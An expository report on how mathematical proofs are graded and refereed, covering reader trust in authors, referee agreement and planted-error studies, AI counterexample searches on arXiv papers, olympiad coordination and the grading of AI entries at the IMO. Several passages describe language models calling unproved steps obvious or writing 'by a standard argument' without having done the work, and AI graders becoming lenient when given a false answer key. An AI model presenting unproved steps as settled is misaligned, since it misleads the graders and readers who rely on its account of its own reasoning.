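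Mathematicians disagree about some kinds of proof more than others. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical ones were valid. The mathematicians divided over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they knew that colleagues might judge these differently. So a grader can expect experts to agree about ordinary complete proofs and plain errors, at least when the proofs are short. Their verdicts on gaps are harder to predict, because they depend on what each expert thinks the author may assume.

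### How readers fill a gap

Weber also recorded how the mathematicians responded to individual assertions, in 225 cases across all the readings. They accepted the assertion immediately in 122 cases, rejected it in 20 and couldn't decide in 6. In the other 77, they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept it.

They constructed something close to a proof in only 15 of those 77 cases. They gave an informal reason in 33 and relied on examples in 19, and the other 10 explanations fitted no category. One participant had to judge the claim, which is true, that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. He worked out that 3² + 1 is 10, said that it seemed fine, and moved on, although one case doesn't prove the claim.

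In Fallis's terms, the reader has accepted an untraversed gap without traversing it either. Weber suggests that participants may have seen how to turn their examples into proofs, or settled for a high degree of confidence. If confidence is enough, a reader can reasonably use other evidence about whether a step is right, including who wrote it.

### The same gap from a colleague and a student

Converting these judgments into points adds more disagreement. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore (2016) had four professors score seven student proofs out of 10. On five of the proofs, the scores differed by at least 3 points. The professors agreed that logical correctness, clarity, fluency and evidence of understanding mattered most, and they all gave little weight to things like notation and grammar. But they still had to judge how serious each error was and what misunderstanding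 had caused it. Four professors are too few to estimate how often graders disagree in general, but their scores show that shared criteria don't guarantee similar marks.

Miller, Infante and Weber (2018), in *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs*, directly studied how a proof's supposed author affects its evaluation. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, describe that study's design and reanalyse its interviews. Nine mathematicians read proofs of three propositions, including the claim that some run of 100 consecutive whole numbers contains no primes. Each proof had a complete version and a shorter one that left out small pieces, such as the definition of a new variable. The interviewer first presented the shorter version as a colleague's work for a lecture. Later the interviewer presented the same text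 as a student's work and asked for a score out of 10.

The mathematicians generally thought the shorter proofs were good when the supposed author was a colleague. One admitted assuming from the start that the proof would be correct. Another was pleased that it left something for students to work out. Most were more critical when the supposed author was a student, though their views varied a lot. One professor was happy with "serious gaps" in an advanced course if the student was using the right concept, but wanted crystal-clear arguments in an introductory proofs course. Three of the nine would be more forgiving in an exam than in homework.

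The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of trust, because changing the author also changed the purpose of the proof. A lecturer's proof has to explain a theorem that nobody doubts, while a student's has to show that the student understands it. The order was also fixed, so everyone had already read the text when they judged it as a student's.

Weber's interviews give more direct evidence of trust. Six of the eight mathematicians said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. Four said they would be quicker to assume a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it, and would work harder to understand the step if it came from a colleague. One of them said that giving every student this benefit of the doubt would mean never finishing the grading.

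Trusting an author with a good record is a reasonable way to save time. Such a mathematician has probably checked an unexplained step, or could fill it in on request, and has a reputation to lose if the step is false. But readers may rely on trust most when they are least able to check a proof themselves. One of Weber's participants said that in an unfamiliar field he would probably just believe a published proof when he got stuck.

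### Does that trust carry over to an AI author?

The first argument for letting AI models omit routine steps is their record. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list AI results from 2026 that include the disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős and proofs of the Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. A model that can produce such results can surely explain why a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors, so failing its proof for leaving that out would be pedantic. A model is also easier to question than a human author, since it can expand any line within minutes, as many times as needed.

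But a track record applies only to a particular model on a particular kind of problem. At the March 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored about twice as much as Claude Opus 4.6, so a grader learns very little from knowing that an AI wrote a proof. The previous year's models did much worse. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) evaluated ten reasoning models. Many got less than 20% of its proofs right, and the best got no more than 60%. Those models are now obsolete, but they already wrote like competent mathematicians, even calling unproved steps obvious.

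Graders may excuse a missing step because they infer that the author understood it, but this inference is weaker when the author is a language model. One of the nine mathematicians in the interviews didn't mind a student's jump from "n² is even" to "n is even", on the grounds that nobody would write it without understanding it. That's usually a fair guess about a person, since people tend to learn a subject's phrases along with its content. A language model can write "by a standard argument" whether or not it has worked out the argument. It also has no career to protect, although the company that announces its proof has a reputation at stake.

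Even a good track record may not be enough reason to trust the unexplained steps in a long proof. Suppose an author is right about 99% of such steps, and a proof depends on 50 of these steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 95%. The same calculation applies to human authors, but they mostly skip steps that other specialists would find easy. A grader can't assume that a model does the same.

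Asking the model for more detail avoids some of these problems, but it gives the grader more to read. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof, said one of the main findings of its second round was "how hard it is to check these solutions", Harvard FAS reported.

De Toffoli and Duede also point out that a proof is special because readers can, in principle, check it without taking anyone's word. This is still true when readers fill a gap themselves, but if they accept the gap because the author is reliable, they are taking that step on testimony, whoever the author is. Mathematicians often do this with each other's papers, and an AI model's strong record could justify accepting some of its missing steps when the aim is to find out whether a theorem is true.

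Trust is much harder to justify when the aim is to score the model's reasoning. A grader who passes a gap because they are sure the model could fill it has assumed the ability the test is meant to measure. A teacher marking a student's proof is in the same position, and the stricter treatment of students makes sense here too. Routine omissions can still pass, but the model should get no credit for a hard step it left out. If the model supplies the missing step when asked, the theorem is as secure as if the step had been there from the start. But the score for the original proof shouldn't change, because the model may have found the step only after the grader pointed out the gap.

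## How consistent are referees, and how many errors do they catch?

Editors want a referee to judge whether a proof's gaps are acceptable and whether the result is new and interesting. Researchers have tested referees in two main ways. Some had separate groups review the same papers and compared the verdicts. Others planted errors in a paper and counted how many the referees reported. Referees who do well on one test may not do well on the other, since two referees who catch every error may still disagree about which correct papers should be published.

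### The same papers, reviewed twice

Two large tests of agreement took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper there normally gets at least three reviewers and an area chair, who runs their discussion and recommends a decision. In 2014, the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each through the whole process twice, with separate committees. They look back at this test in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated it in 2021 with over five times as many papers, and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

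| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the two committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Cohen's kappa, from the counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The committees disagreed on only about a quarter of the papers, but they rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. The third row of the table is more worrying for authors because it shows that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

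The 23% for 2021 may be slightly too low, because it counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Both committees might well have rejected most of these, but without them the share of split decisions is 26.6%. Some authors replied only to the committee that liked their paper more, which could have raised the figure. This happened with 50 papers, but only two of them got in, so it can't explain many of the splits.

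The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 the conference highlighted its best papers as talks or "spotlights". One set of committees chose 29 papers for this and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common.

After the decisions were released, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers that the two committees had decided differently. In 48% of the replies, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. The replies covered only 99 of the 203 papers, and the chairs who replied may have been more careful than those who didn't.

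Sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. The conference normally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers for such flaws, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Errors this serious therefore account for few of the 203 splits, although errors that both committees missed wouldn't show up in the experiment.

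### Agreement between journal referees

Journal referees agree only weakly. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 measurements of agreement from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17, and the mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, so differences between manuscripts accounted for only about a third of the variation in ratings.

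Larger studies tended to find less agreement between referees, possibly because small studies are more likely to be published if they find high agreement. Bornmann and colleagues therefore put less trust in studies that report high agreement.

Some of the low figures may be due to kappa itself, which can be small even when raters often agree. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* makes this argument with data from a German journal. Measured with a different statistic, the journal's reviewers agreed substantially about which papers to accept, though not about which to reject. But the choice of statistic can't explain the NeurIPS result that half the accepted papers would have changed, since that is a simple count.

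### Why merit is harder to agree on than correctness

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the disagreement in 2014 came from reviewers' personal opinions. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general generosity + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

Each reviewer scored several papers and each paper had several reviewers, so a statistical model could estimate how much of the variance in scores came from shared views of a paper's quality (1.28), reviewers' generosity (0.24) and reviewers' personal opinions of a paper (1.27). The conference could correct for generosity, and shared quality made up about half of the remaining variance, or 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27). In a simulation with three reviewers per paper and this much personal opinion, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers the first had accepted.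 The real figure was about 50%, which is within the margin of error for so few accepted papers.

The third part combines disagreement about importance with differences in how carefully reviewers read. If one reviewer finds a false lemma and marks the paper down while two others miss it, the model treats the low score as that reviewer's personal opinion.

Other evidence does suggest that importance is hard to agree on. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time over which was better, though they presumably knew the papers far better than any reviewer did. The mathematics editors in Greiffenhagen's interviews also treated judgements of correctness and importance differently. One would ask an author to suggest someone who had checked the proofs, even a colleague down the hall, but wouldn't want that colleague's opinion on how important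 the work was. The editor regarded correctness as objective, or very nearly so.

Still, referees of empirical papers don't necessarily agree more about soundness than about presentation. *Structured peer review* reports on a trial at 23 Elsevier journals in which reviewers answered fixed questions about 107 manuscripts. They agreed most about the structure and flow of the text (72% of the time). They agreed least about whether the statistics were appropriate and well reported (52%) and whether the data supported the conclusions (53%). These percentages include agreement by chance. An empirical paper rarely contains everything a reader needs to judge its soundness, whereas a proof is supposed to contain everything needed to check it.

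Because a recommendation combines correctness and merit, agreement on it says very little about how well referees find errors. Löwe (2022), in *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers*, demonstrates this with a simple model. Suppose 20 of 100 submissions have a fatal flaw, and two referees catch every one. For each of the 80 sound papers, each referee independently has a 50% chance of finding it good enough for the journal. Both will recommend about 20 of those papers, both will reject 20, and they will split on 40. Together with the 20 flawed papers, they agree on 60 out of 100. Each referee recommends 40% of all submissions, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and

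κ = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.17

So these referees never miss a fatal flaw, yet their kappa is no higher than the average that Bornmann and colleagues found.

Now suppose the two referees have the same taste but each catches only half of the flawed papers. Their kappa is 0.90. If each catches only one in ten, kappa rises to 0.96, because they now agree about nearly all the flawed papers by missing the flaws. Real referees' tastes overlap only in part, so they fall somewhere between these cases. But an editor who saw only the recommendations couldn't tell which kind of referee they had.

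The higher agreement among referees in mathematical fields is hard to interpret. In *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) calculated kappas for one mathematics conference and seven in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems. The mathematics conference had a kappa of 0.78, and the others ranged from 0.20 to 0.56. The average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13. Perhaps mathematicians agree more because they can check whether a proof is correct, but Löwe later suggested that they may just have more similar tastes. The 0.78 also comes from a single conference with 76 papers.

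### How many planted errors do referees find?

Planting errors gives a more direct measure, because the experimenters know what there is to find. Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to this number.

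Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. Over several months, each reviewer received the same three papers, with nine major and five minor errors in each. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

The error they found most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can make the groups differ from the start and so undermine the comparison. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Some of the reviewers who didn't report it might have recommended rejection if they had noticed it.

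The reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, since someone who finds one fatal fault has little reason to list eight others. Journals often use several reviewers, who may find different errors. But neither point is much reassurance about the reviewers who missed the biased randomisation and didn't recommend rejection.

Training helped reviewers a little, and only briefly. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) gave some reviewers a workshop and others a self-study package. On the next paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 for untrained reviewers. The trained groups were also more likely to recommend rejection, which was reasonable for a paper with so many faults. Their advantage had gone when the researchers tested them again six months after the training.

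Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials that covers research up to April 2022, is no more encouraging. Only one trial, of 418 reviewers, measured how many errors they found. Trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane had little confidence in most of the evidence, because the studies were small and left out important information. All the training was also short. It would be unrealistic to expect an afternoon's workshop to turn a weak mathematician into a good referee, and the same may be true in medicine.

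These trials used medical papers, and the planted faults were mostly in how a study was designed or reported, so we can't assume the same detection rates for proofs. A mathematics referee has the whole argument on the page and can sometimes refute a step with a single counterexample. But a false step in a long proof may look exactly like the true ones around it.

### What do mathematics referees actually check?

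Surveys can show how much checking editors expect from mathematics referees, but not how many errors the referees miss. In March 2009, Geist and colleagues sent a short questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals and got 13 answers. The editors rated the importance of correctness at 4.5 out of 5, between novelty at 4.7 and interest at 4.3.

They agreed less on what a referee should do to establish it. Of the eleven who answered, six thought the referee should check all proofs in detail and five thought checking some was enough. One of the six added that in practice they were happy to find a referee who checked some. The editors' estimates of the time needed to check a paper's claims ranged from 5 to 80 hours.

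The questionnaire also asked the editors, who choose the referees and read their reports, what percentage of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average answer was 52.3%. Editors of top journals averaged 61.3% and editors of mid-level journals 42.5%, though each group had only four people. These are guesses, and an editor usually learns that a referee missed an error only if another mathematician finds it later.

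Referees describe very different habits. Greiffenhagen cites a survey by Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and Keith Weber, in which 54 mathematicians differed over whether they checked every detail of a proof or trusted certain authors. One editor told Geist and colleagues that almost nothing needs checking if the results have already been through a seminar or the author is well known, but insists on a full check when a less familiar author submits a good result.

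This saves time, but "refereed" can then describe anything from weeks of work to a glance at the main steps. Greiffenhagen's interviewees had received reports that commented only on the first half of a paper. By the time such a report arrived, the interviewees had often held the paper for months, and one admitted to grudgingly publishing most such papers as they were. Several thought refereeing at lower-ranked journals was almost non-existent. Another thought it could be better there, because those journals ask people who get fewer requests and have more time.

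Greiffenhagen also found that referees seldom discover a plain mistake and more often question a passage they can't follow. Authors can usually fill the gap, but occasionally they can't and withdraw the paper. A referee can therefore expose an error without identifying it, and a count of reported errors would miss such cases.

Readers can't tell how thoroughly referees checked a published proof, because journals don't print the referees' reports. Anyone who uses the proof as a reference solution for grading AI models relies on that check without knowing how thorough it was.

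### AI searches for errors in new papers

AI models can now do some of this checking before a referee sees the paper. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, gives figures from a MathArena study in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and four colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post work before refereeing. The model then searched for explicit counterexamples, cases that meet a theorem's conditions but not its conclusion. A further step verified each counterexample and classified how serious the problem was.

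| Result for the paper | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording fails in some case, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The fall in major errors, from about 6% to 1.5%, is based on very few papers. Major errors appeared in 39 papers in the earlier group and 2 in the later one, where the old rate would have given about 8. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true rate in the later group could easily be double the 1.5%. The fall in papers with any counterexample, from 64% to 39%, is better supported.

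Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that the later papers had improved because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him that they now do this, and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. The errors may instead have only become harder to find, because more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated and a model has more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. During August and September, more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged some use of AI. The figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Having human experts check a sample of the later papers would help, as would comparing papers with and without declared AI use.

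Searching for counterexamples also misses faulty proofs of true theorems. For example, it would not catch the faulty argument that n! is never a square when n is greater than 1 because n! contains exactly one factor of 3. The theorem is true, so no counterexample exists. The search also misses false theorems whose counterexamples are too hard to find. The share of papers with a seriously defective proof could therefore be well above 6%, even if every counterexample the model found was right.

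The figures suggest that referees used to receive a fair number of papers with false main theorems, and that an author can now catch some of these errors at little cost. They also don't measure how well referees perform, because most of these papers had probably not been through journal review yet. Gehrunger recommends checking new papers with AI before posting them, and checking older papers too.

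If authors follow this advice, more of the errors that reach referees will be ones the authors' AI model couldn't find. A referee who runs the manuscript through the same model is likely to miss them too, and will add much less than one who works through the difficult steps independently.

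## What should be done when graders disagree?

When two graders score the same proof differently, one may have missed an error, or they may disagree only about how much a gap matters. Whoever settles the score has to find out which happened and treat the same fault the same way in everyone else's work. Olympiads make the graders meet until they agree. Journals leave the decision to an editor, while large examination boards take one senior examiner's marks as the standard and check everyone else against them. Averaging the scores takes less work, but it works well only if the graders make different mistakes.

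### How an olympiad agrees on a score

Under the IMO's *Regulations*, the team's leader and deputy leader assess each script using the marking scheme, and the coordinators do the same independently. Two coordinators then meet with the team's representatives, normally the leader and deputy. When they agree on a score, both sides sign a form.

Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) that leaders make the best honest case for their students, while coordinators try to be fair across all the teams. People at the IMO joke that this is an "organized fight" between defence lawyers and prosecutors, though Chen finds it much friendlier.

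A leader has at most six scripts to study per problem, and so has time to work out what a student meant by a messy page. A coordinator may have read about a hundred scripts on the same problem and knows how many marks other students lost for the same fault. One weakness is that students write in their own languages, so the leader often has to be both advocate and translator. On the problem Chen marked in 2025, it mattered whether a student had proved something for some prime, for all sufficiently large primes or for all odd primes.

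If the two sides can't agree, they refer the script to the problem captain, and then to the chief coordinator, who runs coordination for the whole contest. If the leader still objects, the chief coordinator reports the dispute to the jury and recommends a score. The jury of team leaders decides by simple majority, and its chair breaks ties.

Disputes seldom reach the jury. According to Chen, the coordinators in 2024 never had to consider taking one there. The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) follows a similar procedure. On the EGMO 2020 website, the chief coordinator introduced the job and hoped not to "have to do much at all". That contest had about 40 coordinators for more than 1,200 solutions.

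EGMO's *Guidelines for the Appeal Committee* replace the full jury with seven leaders. The student's leader and the coordinators each explain their reasoning and suggest a mark. A committee member whose own student's score is in dispute steps aside and acts only as that student's leader. The committee must follow the approved marking scheme. A leader can therefore win by showing that the coordinators misread a proof, but not by complaining that the scheme is harsh. Without that limit, students with persuasive leaders would have an advantage, and every successful appeal would be unfair to students who had already lost points for the same fault.

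### When the scheme doesn't foresee a script

Chen's problem in 2024 was about a snail called Turbo, who has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column contains more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, he remembers where it was and starts again from the top. Contestants had to find the fewest attempts that guarantee a crossing, which is three.

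Turbo can first search the second row until he meets its monster. The monster's column has no other monster, so he can walk straight down it once he gets below the monster. If the monster isn't at the edge of the grid, he can try to go round it on the left and, if that fails, on the right. The row below has only one monster, which can't block both routes. If the monster is at the edge, there is only one way round, and he needs a cleverer plan.

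The scheme had a 1-point item for the main idea in each case. Coordinators usually have to guess what students will do, but here they classified every strategy that needs only three attempts and found that all have a similar structure. This let them prepare for nearly every correct solution, and most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7. Covering all the possibilities made the wording of the items clumsy and long-winded, and Chen spent several meetings explaining them to leaders using figures from an appendix.

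The 2025 problem was harder to prepare for. It concerned functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is never more than cn. Most correct solutions passed through the same milestones, and Chen thinks the scheme gave these reasonable weights. But the coordinators spent a lot of time arguing about a deduction that, as far as Chen knows, no script needed, and they didn't foresee several faults that came up.

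One of these was an example function that worked except for the value f(2) = 8. If a and b are both 2, then 8 would have to divide 4 − 8⁸, and it doesn't. Other students made a small, fixable mistake in counting factors of 2, which made their value of c too low. Some proved an important fact about large primes only under an extra assumption. A grader could reasonably see the wrong constant as a slip worth one point, or as a wrong answer to the problem.

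In such cases the captain has to make sure every script with the same fault loses the same number of points. The 2025 scheme was harsh, and Chen had to call the captain over several times to tell a leader, "yes, it's really this strict." Even so, Chen thought this was the easiest problem to coordinate that year, and most of the others "had a really rough time".

### The editor and the principal examiner

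At a journal, referees send their reports to an editor, who makes the decision. The referees normally don't meet, and often only one of them has checked the proofs, so the editor may never learn that another careful reader would have disagreed. If the reports conflict, the editor can consult another referee or send the objection to the author. The author can then add a missing step, whereas an olympiad contestant can't change a script after the exam.

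An examination board with thousands of scripts can't hold a meeting about each one. Instead, the International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs school-leaving exams in many countries, has one principal examiner set the standard for each part of an exam, according to its guide for chief and principal examiners. The senior team marks a selection of students' answers in advance and uses some of them to train the other examiners. Those examiners must then mark another set acceptably before they start on the live answers.

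After that, the IB inserts more pre-marked answers, called seeds, at random into each examiner's work. Examiners don't know which answers are seeds. Their marks on the seeds can differ from the senior team's only by an amount the IB has set, called the tolerance. The tolerance may be zero for an answer that is clearly right or wrong, and a mark or two for a long essay.

An examiner whose mark on a seed falls outside the tolerance gets the seed back with the senior team's marks and notes. One who keeps missing the tolerance has to stop marking until a senior colleague has discussed the marking with them. If the problem returns, IB staff decide whether to remove the examiner permanently. Seeds won't reveal every unreliable examiner quickly. Someone who marks one answer in ten outside the tolerance has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of marking ten seeds without a miss.

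Seeding keeps examiners to the principal examiner's standard, but it can't show that the standard is right. The IB accepts this and takes no view on what the correct mark should be. A mistake in a seed is therefore especially harmful, because the IB may stop a good examiner who disagrees with the seed's mark and let a bad one continue, and everyone else will learn the mistake from the notes.

The IB also wants its seeds to be clear examples rather than traps, which is sensible for checking whether examiners apply a scheme in the same way. But a grader of AI proofs must also be able to find well-hidden errors, whether or not the author meant to hide them, and clear examples won't test this. To test it, some seeds would need to contain planted errors, like the papers that researchers sent to the BMJ's reviewers.

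### How far averaging helps

When graders can't meet, the simplest solution is to average their scores. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average will be. If one grader's reliability is r, the reliability of the mean of k graders is

rₖ = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Suppose r is 0.34, the average intraclass correlation that Bornmann and colleagues found for journal referees. Of every 100 units of variance in the scores, 34 come from real differences between papers and 66 from the referees' errors. Averaging three referees' scores keeps the 34 units and reduces the error to a third, or 22, if the referees' errors are independent. The reliability of the mean is then 34 / (34 + 22), or about 0.61. The formula gives the same result: 3 × 0.34 / (1 + 2 × 0.34) = 1.02 / 1.68 ≈ 0.61.

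Reaching 0.80 takes eight referees, since seven give only 0.78. Few journals could find eight people to check every paper, but a developer can easily run an AI grader eight times or use eight different models. This makes it important to know whether the errors from those runs or models are independent.

Graders often have some errors in common. They may all use the same faulty reference solution, for example, or trust the same confident phrase. If half of the error variance is common to all the graders, averaging has no effect on that half. The share of a single grader's error variance that remains is

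1/2 + 1/(2k)

For 16 graders this is 0.5 + 0.03, or 53%.

| Number of graders | Error variance left if all errors are independent | Error variance left if half is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% |
| 8 | 13% | 56% |
| 16 | 6% | 53% |

When graders share half of their error variance, the average of sixteen scores is slightly less accurate than the average of two scores whose errors are independent. Averaging a thousand would still leave half of the error variance in place.

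Shared errors also make the graders look more reliable than they are. In the same example, 33 of the 66 units of error are now shared by all the graders. Someone who compares two graders' scores can't distinguish these from the 34 units of real quality, and will estimate one grader's reliability as 0.67. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.97 for the mean of 16 graders, but only 49% of the variance in that mean comes from the papers' quality. Nearly all the rest is shared error.

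When Yeadon and colleagues gave seven AI graders a false answer key, all seven became more lenient. Averaging their verdicts would not have recovered the errors they had stopped reporting. Averaging repeated gradings by one model has the same weakness, because those gradings tend to miss the same errors.

Averaging has another drawback on the olympiad scale. If one grader gives a proof 7 and another gives it 1 because of a gap they consider fatal, the mean is 4. Neither grader thinks the proof deserves a 4, and the mean hides the most useful information, which is that the proof may be invalid.

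### Do meetings make scores more accurate?

A meeting can make a score more accurate when one grader has noticed something the others can check. Suppose three graders read a proof with one fatal error, and each has an independent 40% chance of finding it. The chance that at least two find it is 35%, so a majority vote would do worse than a single grader. But the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If that grader can always convince the others, a meeting catches the error more than twice as often as a vote.

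A grader who finds a plain error can realistically persuade the others by showing them a counterexample. A grader who wrongly suspects an error can also be corrected in a meeting, often by a leader who has understood the student's argument. Discussion fails if nobody has noticed the error, or if a confident colleague talks the grader out of a valid objection.

It is much less clear that meetings help when graders disagree about standards or merit. Each NeurIPS committee discussed its papers before deciding, which may have brought its members to a common view, but a second committee would still have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. In 2014, the real committees also agreed with each other no better than committees that Cortes and Lawrence simulated from a statistical model of scores, without any discussion.

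Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues found with their calculus argument that hearing an objection does not always change a mathematician's mind. If two mathematicians who disagreed about that argument had to settle on a score, one would have to give way, or a captain would have to decide for them. They would then have a uniform score, which is valuable in a contest, but there would be no reason to think it more accurate than either original score.

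We can't tell from the IMO's results how large these effects are, because each script gets one agreed score and nobody knows what a different pair of coordinators and another captain would have given it. A better test would give the same proofs, some with planted errors, to separate panels and record every grader's score before and after discussion. If the panels caught more of the planted errors afterwards, discussion would have improved accuracy rather than only bringing the scores within each panel closer together.

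Even without such a test, graders should write down their scores before they meet, as the IMO's leaders and coordinators do. After they talk, their errors are no longer independent, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right.

### Who should grade an AI company's entry?

An AI system has no team leader, and the company that built it may gain a lot from an extra point. The IMO has long had a rule for a similar conflict of interest. Because the host country provides the coordinators, the leader and deputy leader of the country that proposed a problem coordinate the host students' scripts for it, with the captain's help.

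At first, AI companies had to arrange their own marking. Scientific American reported that in 2024 Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former gold medallists, marked the solutions of Google DeepMind's two systems by the criteria used for the students. In June 2025, a few weeks before that year's contest, Myers wrote in an online discussion among Lean users (Myers and Buzzard, 2025) that a fair comparison would require graders to use the same marking schemes for AI systems as for students. The schemes aren't public, so he thought companies should already have asked the organisers to let some coordinators mark the AI scripts after finishing the students'.

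Google DeepMind did have coordinators mark its solutions that July. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison that IMO coordinators and experts had "officially graded and certified" the results. Dawn (2025) carried a statement released by Google in which IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the score of 35 points. OpenAI chose its own graders. According to Zira Daily, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that three former IMO medallists had independently graded each proof.

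Both companies scored exactly 35, the cut-off for gold, so a single deduction would have ended either one's claim to a gold medal. Chen points out that 45 students tied on that score. Without the official schemes, OpenAI's graders would have had to decide for themselves how many points to deduct for a small gap. This probably made little difference, since the five proofs were complete and OpenAI published them, but it would have mattered much more if the score had included partial credit.

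Some people at the contest objected strongly to how companies sought official approval. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. It contrasts this with real coordination, in which coordinators use a confidential scheme, hear from the leaders, and consult each other and the captain to keep the marks consistent. It adds that no formal agreements or rules governed the companies' participation.

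The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) goes further and calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of coordinators is very different from marking through channels that all the officials have approved. Dolinar's statement is good evidence that the IMO's president endorsed Google's score. But it only partly answers the criticism, because it leaves out how many coordinators read the proofs and whether anyone took the leader's place.

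Even perfect marking would have left some of the companies' claims unchecked. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how it was found, but a claim to have matched students under contest conditions also depends on the time allowed and any human help, which graders can't see in the script. *IMO 2025* therefore called for someone outside the companies to set the conditions and publish them in advance.

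Hiding which system wrote a proof might reduce favouritism, but graders can sometimes recognise a system's style. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes Google's proofs as smooth enough for a textbook and compares OpenAI's to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. A coordinator who had seen a few of each could probably have told them apart.

In its *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025), the committee that runs the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest, recorded a warning about the "immense backlash" at the IMO. Some AI companies had already received invitations to compete at the IOI. According to the committee's *IC 2026 Feb Minutes* (2026), the organisers planned to discuss a more formal AI competition for that year.

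The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, set up a separate competition for models, the *AI Model Track*, in 2026. Its published rules let each registered organisation nominate one jury member, subject to approval. This resembles the IMO, where every team's leader sits on the jury. The track would be safer with EGMO's rule that jury members step aside when their own entry is in dispute.

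The IMO handled AI entries more formally in 2026. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies had to submit their solutions by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organisers evaluated its solutions. A promotional article, 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), reports that Huawei took part at the IMO's invitation and quotes Dolinar confirming Huawei's 42 points. Official graders also marked NVIDIA's entry.

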